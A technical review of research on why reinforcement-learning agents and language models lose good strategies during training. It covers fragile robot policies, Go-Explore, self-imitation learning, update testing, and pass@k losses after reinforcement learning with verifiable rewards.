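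Rahn and colleagues then compared successful and failing policies produced by updates to the same TD3 policy. Both usually earned reward at almost the same rate until the failing one made a misstep. In Walker2D, a two-legged robot, the misstep ended the episode. HalfCheetah's episodes don't end early, so the robot got stuck in a position that earned little reward, though it sometimes recovered. The failing policy kept nearly all of the gait, but a small change in its actions made the robot fall.

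Variable rewards can't explain these failures, because the test environment had no randomness. The failures may be temporary. Each of the 1,000 updates started from the same saved policy, so the experiment does not measure whether the next update would have reversed them. Rahn and colleagues also gradually changed the weights of one policy into those of another with a similar return. The return usually stayed high along the way when both policies came from the same training run, but it often dropped sharply when they came from different runs. Within a run, the agent seems to move through a connected region of good policies with failing ones scattered among them.

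These failures also complicate the test with saved policies. Suppose 20 runs each reach a good policy that has a 10% chance of failing after the next update, and training stops after that update. About two of the runs would end with a failing policy, and running the final copy for thousands of episodes would not show that the policy worked well one update earlier. Researchers would need to test several copies saved close together, both at the end of training and around the earlier high point.

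#### Later work on fragile policies

Jabs, Mohan and Lindauer (2026), in *Moments Matter*, tried to make PPO policies less fragile. They suspected that updates become erratic when the critic's value estimates do not track post-update returns. They therefore trained a critic to predict the whole distribution of returns and penalised either its skewness (asymmetry) or its kurtosis (the weight of its tails). The table gives the standard deviation of post-update returns, averaged over ten runs, and the correlation between the critic's values and returns under ordinary PPO.

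| Task | Correlation | PPO | Skewness penalty | Kurtosis penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 0.49 | 106 | 98 | 77 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.74 | 265 | 288 | 413 |
| Hopper | 0.50 | 234 | 142 | 58 |
| Walker2D | 0.20 | 799 | 227 | 196 |

The kurtosis penalty reduced the spread by 75% in Walker2D, with similar final returns, but increased it by more than half in HalfCheetah. A distributional critic without a penalty increased the spread in Walker2D, to a standard deviation of 1,246. The penalties helped in the three tasks with weaker correlations, which fits the researchers' suspicion that a poor critic causes the fragility, but four tasks are too few to establish this.

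Why the kurtosis penalty works is also unclear. In the printed formula, the penalty depends on the situation but not on the action, so it acts like a higher baseline, which can make updates less likely to commit the policy to the actions it happens to sample. The policies may have become more stable for that reason, without learning to avoid situations with extreme outcomes.

The training method also seems to affect how fragile a policy is. *Continual Reinforcement Learning with Neuroevolution* (2026) measures how large random changes to a network's weights can be before half of 64 altered copies fail a task the original solved. Policies trained with evolution strategies, which improve a network by scoring randomly altered copies of it, tolerated changes 2.2 to 5.7 times as large as PPO policies did, depending on the definition of failure. The tasks were simple control and grid-world problems,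 and random changes may do more or less damage than training updates.

### Agents that improved and then got worse

Two studies of a task called OneMax give clearer evidence of lasting loss. In this task, an evolutionary algorithm has to find a hidden string of n bits by testing candidate strings and counting how many bits match. At each step, a reinforcement-learning agent receives the best count so far, f, and chooses the population size λ. The step then uses about 2λ tests, and the agent should minimise the total number of tests.

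A good strategy is already known from theory, which is to set the population size λ to √(n/(n − f)), where n is the number of bits and f is the number that match. With 100 bits, λ should be about 2 when 75 match and 10 when 99 match. Researchers can therefore compare each saved policy with this strategy as well as with the agent's own best result.

*On the Importance of Reward Design in Reinforcement Learning-based Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (Nguyen, Le and colleagues, 2025) trained Double DQN agents on this task. The reward at each step was the number of extra bits matched minus the number of tests used. Each agent trained for 500,000 steps. The researchers saved its policy every 2,000 steps and ran each saved policy with 100 random seeds, then ran the top five with 1,000 seeds to pick the best.

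With 100 bits and the reward divided by n, the agents found good policies early in training but later got worse. Their best policies needed 584 tests on average, compared with 593 for the theoretical rule limited to the same choices of λ. Nguyen and colleagues counted a saved policy as a hit if its average was within a quarter of a standard deviation of the theoretical rule's average. The hit rate was 29% over all of training, 18% over the second half and 9% over the last quarter. It must therefore have been about 40% in the first half and 27% in the third quarter.

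Measurement noise is too small to explain this decline. The hit range extends 32 tests on either side of the theoretical average, and an average over 100 seeds has a standard error of about 13. A policy exactly as good as the theoretical rule would therefore count as a hit almost 99% of the time. The learning curves show that the agents needed more tests as training went on, so they did not leave the range by becoming much better than the rule. They ended up choosing a population size of 1 in nearly every situation.

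The decline depended on the size of the problem. With 50 bits, every saved policy was a hit, partly because good and bad policies differ little at that size. With 200 or 300 bits, no saved policy was a hit, so the hit rate can't show whether those agents ever had a good strategy to lose.

#### What caused the decline

Nguyen and colleagues attribute the decline to too little exploration, but raising the rate of random actions from 20% to as much as 50% did not prevent it. Subtracting a constant from every reward worked much better. With the best constant for each size, roughly 90% of saved policies were hits at sizes up to 200 bits. The researchers explain that this subtraction makes the network's initial estimates too optimistic. The agent lowers its estimate of each action it tries, so untried actions look better by comparison.

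However, subtracting a constant from the reward at every step also changes the agent's objective, because episodes vary in length. If the penalty for each step rises by 3, a step with λ = 1 has a penalty of about 5 instead of 2, and a step with λ = 8 has a penalty of about 19 instead of 16. Small populations usually need more steps, so they become less attractive even to an agent that has explored everything. The improvement therefore does not clearly show that the agents had explored too little.

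Nguyen, Le and colleagues (2025) later identified another cause in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration*. The agents had discounted future rewards by 1% per step, which gives a planning horizon of about 100 steps, but a good run on a 100-bit problem takes about 150 steps. A large population uses more tests at first and saves tests later, so a short horizon favours small populations. With the original reward and no discounting, the best policies needed 550 tests instead of 644, and the excess over the theoretical rule during training fell by 77%.

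Subtracting a constant from the rewards and removing the discount did not work well together. With 100 bits, doing both made the agents' excess over training about 12 times larger than subtracting the constant alone. The objective, the amount of exploration and the stability of learning all seem to matter, and the experiments do not separate their effects.

PPO did worse. With the original reward, it stopped improving after about 40,000 steps, before reaching a good policy. With the reward divided by n and a longer run of two million steps, it improved at first, then gradually got worse, settled on the same poor policy and did not recover with more training.

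Agents that always chose the smallest population did not give up average return for steadier totals, though they might look cautious or caught in Vivanti's boring policy trap. Each step used a small, steady number of tests, but the total was neither small nor steady. The positive constants that Nguyen and colleagues tried made learning fail at this size, and even the best policies from those runs averaged about 680 tests, with a standard deviation of about 214, compared with 128 for the theoretical rule.

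Dividing the reward by n raised the overall hit rate from 5% to 29%. Because the division shrinks the mean and the spread together, this result doesn't show that variance was the problem. A test of variance would need to change the spread of the rewards while keeping their means the same.

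## Experiments that store or protect the best behaviour found

Changing how an agent is trained can help show why it lost a strategy. If researchers store a good strategy outside the network and the agent then does well, losing track of the strategy was probably part of why it had done poorly. This inference gets weaker the more the intervention changes other parts of training.

### Detachment and derailment

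*Go-Explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2019) describes two ways an agent can lose a promising line of exploration. One, called detachment, can affect agents that receive a bonus for exploring unfamiliar places. In the paper's example, an agent starts between two mazes. It explores half of the west maze, switches to the east maze by chance, and explores all of that. The rest of the west maze still offers a bonus, but the path to it no longer does, and the agent's network has probably forgotten the way.

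Derailment happens when the agent tries to return to a place it has already found, but the random actions that help it find new places take it off the route. If a route needs 300 exact actions and exploration gives each a 1% chance of being wrong, the agent completes the route only about 5% of the time. Fewer random actions would make the return easier, but would also make the agent less likely to find anything new once it got there.

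The west maze may never have earned the agent a high reward, so detachment is not always abandonment.

### How Go-Explore works

Go-Explore keeps an archive of places outside any neural network. It groups similar situations into cells, in the simplest version by shrinking each frame of a video game to a grey image of 11 by 8 pixels. For each cell, it stores the actions that led there, the state of the simulator, the score and the length of the route. It then repeats four steps:

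1. Choose a cell from the archive, with a preference for those it has explored less.
2. Return to that cell without exploring, usually by restoring the saved state of the simulator.
3. Explore from there with 100 random actions, repeating the previous action 95% of the time.
4. Add any new cells, and replace a stored route if the new one has a higher score or reaches the same score in fewer steps.

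This produces fixed lists of actions, which fail if the game varies slightly. A later phase trains a network to play from the screen. The agent starts near the end of a stored route and practises with PPO until it scores at least as well as the route did from that point. Its starting point then moves back in stages to the beginning of the game. The game also repeats some of the agent's actions at random, so the policy has to learn to recover from them.

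A network could fail to learn a winning route even when that route was stored. In the 2019 experiments on Montezuma's Revenge, only 40% of attempts with one stored route succeeded, while all five attempts that used ten routes each succeeded. Training could also diverge after finding a good policy, leaving the network unable to follow a route that was still in the archive. Ecoffet and colleagues therefore saved the network about every 13 million frames, tested a sample of the copies and retested the best one.

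### Scores and the role of resets

*First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2021) reports the scores below for a later version. Pitfall, like Montezuma's Revenge, has very rare rewards, and its many small penalties discourage exploration. The scores are historical, as the earlier methods date from 2020 or before.

| Player | Montezuma's Revenge | Pitfall |
|---|---|---|
| Best earlier method | 11,618 | 0 |
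| Average human | 4,753 | 6,463 |
| Go-Explore with resets, no game knowledge | 43,791 | 6,954 |
| Go-Explore with resets and game knowledge | 1,731,645 | 102,571 |
| Go-Explore with game knowledge, no resets | 97,728 | 20,093 |

"Game knowledge" means that the archive defined cells by features such as the character's room and position. This made a large difference, because an archive is useful only if it stores important places as separate cells.

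Restoring the simulator to a saved state prevents derailment and saves time. In the 2019 version, it reduced the number of simulated steps at least tenfold compared with replaying the stored actions. The version without resets trains a policy to follow the stored route from cell to cell, so it can still fail on the way. Its scores were much lower, but they were still rising when training ended, and the two versions also trained the final policy differently. The difference in scores therefore does not show how much resets alone contributed.

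The version without resets still scored far above the earlier methods, so resets can't explain the whole improvement. But it also used game knowledge, which the best earlier method may have lacked, and trained on its own past successes, so the comparison doesn't isolate the archive's effect either.

Ecoffet and colleagues made a closer comparison using a simulated robot arm that had to put an object on a particular shelf and was rewarded only for succeeding. They tested Go-Explore against PPO with an exploration bonus based on the same cells. After 2 billion frames, the PPO agents had never received the reward. Go-Explore found successful routes within 20 million frames of exploration, and its later training produced a reliable policy in 99% of runs. The PPO agents received bonuses for touching the object but never learned to grasp it reliably, which the researchers attribute to derailment.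 Because Go-Explore had both an archive and resets, this experiment does not separate the effects of detachment and derailment.

### Training again on past successes

Self-imitation learning leaves the agent's exploration alone and changes what it learns from. Oh, Guo and colleagues (2018), in *Self-Imitation Learning*, store past episodes and train the agent again on the actions that turned out better than it now expects. For an action a in situation s, followed by a return R, the losses are

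policy loss = −log π(a|s) · (R − V(s))₊

value loss = ½ (R − V(s))₊²

Here π(a|s) is the action's current probability, V(s) is the critic's estimate of the return, and (x)₊ means x if it is positive and zero otherwise. Reducing these losses makes a successful action more probable and raises the value estimate. If R is no higher than V(s), the stored action has no effect. The further R exceeds V(s), the more often the method draws that action from storage.

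Oh and colleagues added self-imitation to advantage actor-critic (A2C), a policy-gradient method with a critic. On Montezuma's Revenge, A2C alone often picked up the first key in its best episodes but did not learn to do so consistently. Berseth's best-experience gap is meant to detect this kind of failure. With self-imitation, the agent quickly learned to fetch the key and then to open a door with it. It scored 2,500, while the best of three methods with exploration bonuses scored 273.

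Across 49 Atari games, self-imitation raised the median score from 96% to 139% of the human level and improved the score in 35 of them. Adding it to PPO helped on three of six simulated robot tasks. Its advantage over plain PPO was larger when the researchers delayed the rewards, which made good episodes rarer.

Storing good episodes was not enough by itself. Oh and colleagues also tested an agent that replayed successes with the same priorities but applied a standard correction for old data, multiplying each update by the action's current probability divided by its probability at the time. The agent's median score was 47%, worse than A2C without any replay. The researchers suspect the correction is responsible, because it shrinks the update when the policy has moved away from the stored action, which is when the agent is losing the strategy. If an action's probability has fallen from 50%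 to 1%, the correction makes the update a fiftieth as large.

Self-imitation can also make an agent commit to a strategy too early. In a small grid world, many agents learned to collect two nearby apples and ignored a more valuable treasure. Only the agent that combined self-imitation with an exploration bonus consistently learned to collect everything. On the Atari game James Bond, self-imitation lowered the score from 399 to 311. Oh and colleagues found that using less self-imitation, or giving it less weight late in training, solved such problems. On Venture, the agent had nothing to imitate because it never earned a reward.

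### Why a memory of successes favours luck

Suppose the vault in the maze from the start of the report holds 100 coins with probability 0.05 and is otherwise empty, while the door always has 10. The agent usually goes to the door, so V is 10. In 100 visits to the vault, it finds about five full ones, each worth +90 relative to V, and 95 empty ones, each worth −10. The total is about −500, so ordinary updates correctly move the policy away from the vault.

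Self-imitation ignores visits that found the vault empty, so one pass through the stored episodes adds 450 in favour of the vault, and a second makes the overall total positive. Prioritised sampling would replay the five jackpots many more times. The value loss makes the problem worse by raising V above 10, so that every trip to the door returns less than V.

If the probability is 0.15, the same bias is useful because, after a run of empty visits, a stored jackpot can bring the agent back to a vault that is worth more than the door. An optimism bonus could do this too, but it would depend on how rarely the agent had tried the vault, not on how well its best visit went. To judge whether going back is a good idea, the agent would have to remember the empty visits as well as the jackpot.

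Oh and colleagues' justification for the method has the same limit. No policy has a higher expected return than the best one, so a policy's average return is a lower bound on what the agent could achieve, but a single return is a reliable one only in a deterministic environment. Most of the experiments used nearly deterministic Atari games, so they hardly test what happens when success is due to luck.

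Go-Explore has a related weakness, which Ecoffet and colleagues call the busy-highway problem. An agent can reach its goal by running across a highway or by taking a longer route over a bridge. If the simulator is deterministic during exploration, the agent will eventually find a sequence of steps that avoids every car. Go-Explore keeps this route because it is shorter, but no policy could follow it safely in real traffic. Storing bridge routes as well would help. Ecoffet and colleagues also expect that an agent would learn to take the bridge if it had to return to earlier states in varying traffic, without resetting the simulator.

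### Recent work on rare successes

More recent methods apply the same idea to tasks where nearly every early attempt fails. In *What Does It Take For A Generalist Robot Policy To Adapt* (2026), the robot succeeds in only 2–5% of attempts early in training. The method therefore keeps successful episodes in a separate store and draws 20% of each training batch from it. In a batch of 64 steps, about 13 come from known successes, compared with perhaps two or three if the batch reflected the success rate. The store initially contains demonstrations, so it preserves those as well as behaviour the robot found itself.

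*Match or Replay* (2026) adds successful episodes to PPO's training data and treats them as if the current policy had produced them. Like self-imitation learning, the method avoids the correction that would reduce the influence of old successes.

*Transform-Invariant Generative Ray Path Sampling for Efficient Radio Propagation Modeling* (2026) trains a model to find the paths that radio signals can take through a scene. Valid paths are a tiny fraction of the candidates, and this scarcity of positive examples can make training collapse to a trivial solution in which the model assigns zero to every path. The collapse doesn't require an aversion to variable rewards, though it looks like extreme caution. Returning to scenes with known successes made training more stable.

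In *Endpoint Replay* (2026), an agent with a memory 50 times smaller than an ordinary store of recent experience performed just as well on a simulated pinball task. Similar methods exist for language models. *Measuring and Mitigating Solution Mode Collapse in RLVR* (2026) proves that, under idealised conditions, replay keeps the probability of a stored solution from vanishing.

These methods preserve old successes and also give successes more weight. A researcher could separate the two effects by comparing a permanent store with one that gives the same extra weight to recent successes but deletes them after a few updates. If only the permanent store helped, that would be stronger evidence that the agent had been forgetting.

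### Testing each update before accepting it

A bad update can also destroy a good strategy, as the fragile walking policies showed. Ahmed, Bergou and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing Policy Gradient Methods via Reward Profiling*, try to prevent this by testing each new policy before the agent adopts it. Their method runs E episodes with each candidate policy and compares the average returns. It has three variants:

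- Lookback keeps the new policy if it scores at least as well as the old one.
- Mixup averages the weights of the old and new policies, then keeps the better of the old policy and the blend.
- Three-Points chooses the best of the old policy, the new policy and the blend.

Ahmed and colleagues tested the variants on eight simulated control tasks with five random seeds each. They used PPO, TRPO (which limits how much each update can change the policy) and DDPG (an off-policy method that is often unstable). The table gives the average final return without profiling and with Three-Points.

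| Task | DDPG | PPO | TRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| BipedalWalker | −116 → −59 | −52 → 9 | 105 → −28 |
| CarRacing | −85 → −18 | −63 → 31 | −73 → 42 |
| LunarLander | −117 → 37 | −7 → −41 | −15 → 94 |
| Ant | 141 → 378 | 823 → 864 | 898 → 838 |
| HalfCheetah | 576 → 931 | 97 → 96 | 228 → 392 |
| Hopper | 1,190 → 1,492 | 826 → 634 | 1,196 → 724 |
| Walker2D | 114 → 268 | 186 → 126 | 260 → 231 |
| Humanoid | −120 → 57 | 58 → 48 | 69 → 47 |

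Three-Points improved DDPG on all eight tasks, but PPO and TRPO on only three each, and many of the differences are small compared with the variation between seeds. The pattern fits the idea that bad updates do the most harm in algorithms that do little to limit them, such as DDPG. Ahmed and colleagues describe the gains for TRPO on BipedalWalker as minimal, but TRPO's return fell from 105 to below zero with every variant.

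On CarRacing, all three variants of DDPG had exactly the same average return, −17.6. The test may have rejected almost every update and left the agents near their starting policies. If so, the higher score would mean that profiling kept DDPG from getting worse but didn't help it learn to drive.

#### The cost of a reliable test

With E = 5, profiling added about 20% to the running time, but five episodes are very few for comparing two policies. If returns have a standard deviation of 40 and an update raises the mean by 5, the test would reject the update 42% of the time. It would accept an update that lowered the mean by 5 just as often. With 50 episodes per policy, both error rates would still be about 27%.

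Ahmed and colleagues prove that an accepted update lowers the true return by at most 2ε, with probability at least 1 − δ over all T updates, if

E ≥ (B²/2ε²) ln(2T/δ)

where B is the largest possible return. For 1,000 updates, an ε of 5% of B and a δ of 0.05, this requires about 2,100 episodes for each policy at every update. Even then, small losses can add up over many updates if the method measures the old policy afresh each time. If it keeps the old score instead, a lucky score can block later improvements.

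When the researchers compared test sizes, learning was erratic with 10 or 20 episodes per test, best with 50 to 100 and slow with 200. The main experiments used only five. A more accurate test can also slow learning by rejecting updates that lower the return at first but would lead to a better policy later.

A small test can make an agent appear to have a risk attitude. Suppose the vault is full with probability 0.1, so that it and the door both average 10 coins. If the test compares five visits to each, the vault is empty on all five visits 59% of the time, so the test usually favours the door even though the means are equal. With the opposite skew, the test would usually favour the variable option, as in Denrell's analysis.

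### Separating the causes

Of these experiments, self-imitation most directly tests whether an agent forgets its successes, because it leaves the environment and exploration method unchanged. But an A2C agent that picked up the key once may never have learned to do it reliably, and so may have had little to forget. To isolate forgetting, researchers could wait until an agent repeats a strategy consistently, then continue training with and without a store of those episodes.

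Researchers could isolate the effect of exploratory noise by giving every agent the same archive and varying only the number of random actions taken while returning to a stored state. Reward profiling comes closer to isolating the effect of bad updates, but rejecting an update also changes which episodes the agent sees next.

None of these interventions can show that an agent abandoned a strategy because of its variance. In a nearly deterministic game, returns vary little. In a noisy task, a memory of successes can override the agent's objective. Suppose a designer penalises variance, and the agent correctly chooses the door over a vault that is full with probability 0.15. Self-imitation that uses returns without the penalty could lead the agent back to the vault, raising its average return from 10 toward 15. That would look like the recovery of a lost strategy, even though the agent had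 estimated the odds correctly and followed its objective when it left.

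## Language models: solutions lost during reinforcement learning

Lost strategies are easier to measure in a language model than in a game-playing agent because researchers can give the model the same problem hundreds of times before and after training and count the correct answers. Several studies have found that training raises a model's average accuracy but leaves it practically unable to solve some problems it used to solve occasionally.

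### Eight answers to one problem

In this kind of training, the model writes several answers to a problem, and a program gives each answer a reward of 1 if it is correct and 0 otherwise. GRPO, the method that Jiang and colleagues started from, subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward. If one answer in a group of eight is correct, it counts as +0.875 and each of the others as −0.125. The update then pushes up the probabilities of the tokens (words or pieces of words) in the correct answer and pushes down those in the others.

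If all eight answers are wrong, their rewards all equal the group average, and the problem contributes nothing to the update. A model that solves a problem 1% of the time gets all eight answers wrong 92% of the time (0.99 to the eighth power). Even if training returns to the problem 20 times, there is a 20% chance that all 160 answers are wrong, assuming the success rate stays at 1%. Some versions of GRPO also divide each reward's difference from the average by the group's standard deviation. This triples the weight of a single correct answer in eight but doesn't help when all eight are wrong.

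A problem with a 1% success rate has a 92% chance of being solved at least once in 256 attempts, so it can count as solvable in an evaluation and still give almost no signal when training samples only a few answers at a time. Larger training groups help. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* that, at a 5% success rate, increasing the group from eight answers to 32 reduces the chance that all are wrong from 66% to 19%.

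### How common solutions crowd out rare ones

A rare solution can also lose probability to a common one that is equally correct. Suppose a model solves a problem by a common method 40% of the time and by a rare method 1% of the time. The other 59% of its answers are wrong, spread evenly over 59 different mistakes. If each method and each mistake were a button on the machine with the gold, silver and blank buttons, one exact update with a step size of 1 would raise the common method from 40% to 46% and lower the rare one from 1% to 0.91%. Both methods have the same advantage, but the update raises each method's score in proportion to how often the model already uses it.

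Under exact updates, the gold button eventually recovered because its reward was higher than silver's, but the rare method earns no more than the common one. Its share of the correct answers keeps shrinking until nearly every answer is correct and the updates fade to zero. With sampled answers, the rare method can occasionally gain when a group favors it by chance, but the common method is reinforced far more often. In a real language model, the methods also share weights, so training on one can help or harm another.

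### Rewards that do not say which solution to keep

*Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) explains why the reward can't prevent this loss. All policies that always answer correctly have a mean reward of 1, whether they use one solution or a hundred, so maximising the mean doesn't favour those with more solutions.

Many training methods add a penalty for moving away from the starting model:

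E[v] − β KL(π‖a)

Here v is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, π is the policy and a is the starting model. KL(π‖a) measures how far the policy's probabilities have moved from the starting model's, and β sets the size of the penalty. If the policy could take any form, the best one would be the starting model with the probability of every correct answer multiplied by exp(1/β) and all the probabilities then rescaled to add up to one. The correct answers would keep their relative probabilities. As β approaches zero, this policy approaches what Dymetman calls the filtered model, which is the starting model with the wrong answers removed. If the starting model gives three correct answers probabilities of 10%, 22% and 18%, the filtered model gives them 20%, 44% and 36%.

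A real network may be unable to represent the filtered model. Dymetman demonstrates this with sequences of three tokens, each 0, 1 or 2. A sequence is correct if its first and last tokens match, as they do in nine of the 27 sequences. The policy chooses the last token based only on the middle one, so its choice cannot depend on the first. At β = 0.2, the best policy that training found put 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At β = 0.1, it put 97% on 000 alone. As β shrank, the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads its probability, fell from about 3.1 to 0.04. The filtered model's entropy is about 2.0.

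This policy class can preserve more variety, but only with much lower accuracy. The policy in the class that best covers the filtered model is correct only 39% of the time, hardly better than the starting model's 35%, while the collapsed policy is almost always correct. The example therefore shows a conflict between accuracy and variety in a limited network, as well as a weakness of the objective. The limited network is not the only cause of the collapse, because training with a small β still collapsed when Dymetman used a policy class that could represent the filtered model exactly. Dymetman presents the wider argument about language models as a qualitative prediction without a formal guarantee.

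#### Losing variety without avoiding variance

This loss of variety is easy to confuse with risk aversion. If a model answers a problem correctly with probability p, the variance of its reward is p(1 − p). Two policies with the same accuracy on a problem therefore have the same variance, even if one always uses the same method and the other uses many. Accuracy on a single problem determines both the mean and the variance of the reward, so a policy can't make its reward on that problem steadier without changing its accuracy.

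Policies with the same mean reward across several problems can differ in how many of those problems they can solve. Suppose one model solves each of ten problems half the time, and another always solves five of them and never solves the rest. Both have a mean reward of 0.5. With eight attempts at each problem, the first model solves nearly every problem at least once, while the second still solves only five. The second model's total score also varies less, so training that moved a model from the first pattern to the second could look like a preference for safety, even though an objective based only on the mean favours neither pattern.

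### Testing models before and after training

The most influential measurements come from *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025), which compared the pass@k of trained models with that of their starting models. The mathematics tests covered Llama-3.1-8B and several Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, on six benchmarks ranging from school arithmetic to competition problems. Other tests covered programming and problems with pictures.

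The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but the starting models overtook them when both were given tens or hundreds of attempts. On Minerva, a set of university-level science and mathematics problems, the 32-billion-parameter starting model was about 9 percentage points ahead with 128 attempts. In a separate run on competition problems, accuracy on the training set rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, fell steadily.

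Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the starting models' lead. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest arithmetic problems, which each model solved less than 5% of the time. The starting model gave at least one answer with valid reasoning on 24 of 25 such problems that it had solved, and the trained model did so on 23 of 25. The same pattern appeared in programming, where a program that passes all its tests is very unlikely to be a guess.

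Yue and colleagues also found that the starting model could solve nearly every 2024 AIME problem that the trained model solved. For two of these problems, the starting model gave fairly high probabilities to the trained model's answers. They conclude that training made existing solutions more reliable without adding new ones. The probabilities from two problems are weak evidence about whole solutions, but the comparison of solved problems supports the same conclusion.

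#### Entropy collapse is only part of the cause

As training continues, a model's entropy usually falls and its answers become more similar, which is often called entropy collapse. Yue and colleagues tried to reverse this by raising the trained model's temperature, which makes its token choices more random, until its entropy matched the starting model's. Pass@k improved slightly but stayed below the starting model's. Adding randomness at every token does not restore the particular sequence of steps that a lost solution needs.

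Other changes to the training did not solve the problem either. Increasing the group size from 8 to 32 answers raised pass@k slightly. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the starting model left accuracy about the same but lowered pass@128 a lot. This fits Dymetman's warning that a small penalty does not guarantee variety. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) adds that a single entropy target works badly across different problems, because easy ones benefit from more concentrated answers while borderline ones need variety.

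Yue and colleagues also tested a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on the written reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, a much stronger model, instead of with reinforcement learning. Its pass@k, by contrast, was well above the starting model's at every k they plotted, so a model of that size could learn more solutions from examples of them.

### Problems gained and problems lost

A fall in pass@k can hide new abilities because it is the net result of gains and losses. Chen and colleagues therefore followed individual problems during training. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 competition problems for 20 passes, sampling eight answers to each problem. Some problems that the starting model had failed 256 times became solvable, mostly early in training, but a larger number of solvable problems became unsolvable.

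On OlympiadBench, a set of 675 difficult problems, an ordinary policy-gradient method lowered pass@256 from 78.5% to 68.7%, a net loss of about 66 problems. On the 272 Minerva problems, the net loss was about 23. Between the fifth and twentieth training passes, average accuracy on these two benchmarks rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

Chen and colleagues describe most of this training as overtraining with respect to pass@256. If one answer in eight is correct, at least one success in 256 attempts is already practically certain, so further training can make the model more reliable but can hardly raise pass@256. It still concentrates probability on the most common solutions.

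The proposed remedy, Bayesian Boundary Gating, gives most weight to problems the model failed in all eight attempts and none to those it solved at least four times. It uses a reward of −1 for wrong answers and does not subtract the group's average reward, so a group of only wrong answers still produces an update. Lowering the probability of those answers raises the total probability of all others, including correct ones the model has not yet sampled.

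The table shows pass@1 and pass@256, in percent, for a training method that gives correct answers less weight than wrong ones. The last column shows results for the same method with gating added.

| Benchmark | Before training | 5 passes | 20 passes | With gating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 64.5 / 96.2 | 74.0 / 96.6 | 76.5 / 94.4 | 75.6 / 96.6 |
| OlympiadBench | 28.5 / 78.5 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 37.1 / 78.5 |
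| MinervaMath | 24.4 / 80.9 | 36.0 / 79.4 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 37.1 / 81.1 |
| AIME 2025 | 7.4 / 53.3 | 9.1 / 53.3 | 9.7 / 53.3 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

Gating kept pass@256 at or above its starting level on all four benchmarks, with a small loss of accuracy on the first three. Stopping after five passes gave much of the same protection. The gain on AIME is only three problems out of 30, and each result comes from one training run. Some of the gain in accuracy may also come from the model learning to put the answer where the checker looks for it, since the starting model's scores rose on every benchmark when Chen and colleagues accepted a correct answer anywhere in the response.

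In a more direct test, Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems it had failed eight times out of eight. This raised pass@256 above the starting model's on the harder benchmarks. Updating only on problems with more successes could lower pass@256, with larger falls as the number of successes rose. The training method can therefore increase the number of problems a model solves within 256 attempts, even without outside solutions. The tests covered only 7-billion-parameter models and one training set, so the result may not hold for larger models or more varied training.

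#### Results from larger models

*Ring-Zero* (2026) reports that a much larger model, with a trillion parameters, also gained solutions early when trained directly from its pretrained state. Its pass@1024 rose at first and then levelled off, while its pass@1 kept rising. The paper describes an early phase that unlocks dormant abilities and a later one that makes them reliable. Unlike the smaller models in Yue and colleagues' study, this model kept its early gains over the reported period.

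*What Broke & Why* (2026) reports the more familiar pattern for Qwen3-14B. The model's pass@1 rose by 2.1 percentage points and its scores at 4 to 16 attempts rose by about 4.8, but its pass@64 fell from 66.7% to 63.3%. If the test set had 30 problems, this apparent loss of variety would be a difference of one problem, from 20 solved to 19.

### Rare or impossible

A language model normally gives every possible token a probability above zero, so it can still produce a solution that it failed to find in 256 attempts. If the success rate on a problem falls from 1% to 0.01%, pass@256 falls from 92% to 2.5%. At the lower rate, 23,000 attempts would still have a 90% chance of producing a correct answer.

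*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* argues that ordinary reinforcement learning can only exploit, preserve or collapse what the starting model already contains. Strictly speaking, however, the starting model can produce any answer, even if only very rarely, so a claim that training has added or removed a solution must specify the number of attempts. A solution that has become rare rather than impossible can also return, because training still reinforces a success that appears in a training group.

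Evaluation settings can make a rare solution unreachable during a test. Yue and colleagues and Chen and colleagues both used a temperature of 0.6, which makes likely tokens even more likely, and a rule called top-p, which discards the least likely tokens once the others have a total probability of at least 95%. Suppose a solution depends on choosing the less likely of two tokens. If that token's probability is 20%, the temperature reduces it to 9%, and the model can still choose it. If training halves the original probability to 10%, the temperature reduces it to 2.5%, and top-p then discards the token, so the solution cannot appear in the test. This effect can exaggerate losses, though Yue and colleagues' test with a higher temperature suggests that it does not explain all of them.

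A problem can also be solved in one set of attempts and not in another by chance. Suppose a model solves a problem once in one set of 256 attempts and never in another. Chen and colleagues calculate that if the success rate had not changed, the single success would be equally likely to fall in either set. With five successes, the chance that all of them would fall in the first set is about 3%, and with seven it is below 1%. If the trained model never solves a problem, one success by the starting model is therefore weak evidence that the solution was lost, while seven successes are much stronger evidence.

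Random variation should produce about as many gains as losses across a benchmark. It can explain many of the individual changes, but not why so many more OlympiadBench problems became unsolved than solved.

### Solving problems that give no signal

Some problems are so hard for a model that it almost never starts to learn them, because it gets too little reward signal. Failure on these problems is usually not abandonment, because the model has no established solution to lose. But the same lack of signal can keep a model from recovering a solution that has become rare.

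In *POPE*, Qu, Setlur and colleagues (2026) selected problems that Qwen3-4B-Instruct had failed to solve in 128 long attempts. They first tried an entropy bonus, which rewards the model for choosing tokens more randomly. Entropy rose out of control, and the share of problems the model solved at least once in eight attempts stayed close to the share under ordinary training.

The bonus encourages randomness at every token, whether or not it leads toward a solution. This is a serious problem in long answers. If the extra randomness adds a 0.1% chance of a fatal mistake at each token, fewer than 1% of 5,000-token answers will avoid such a mistake.

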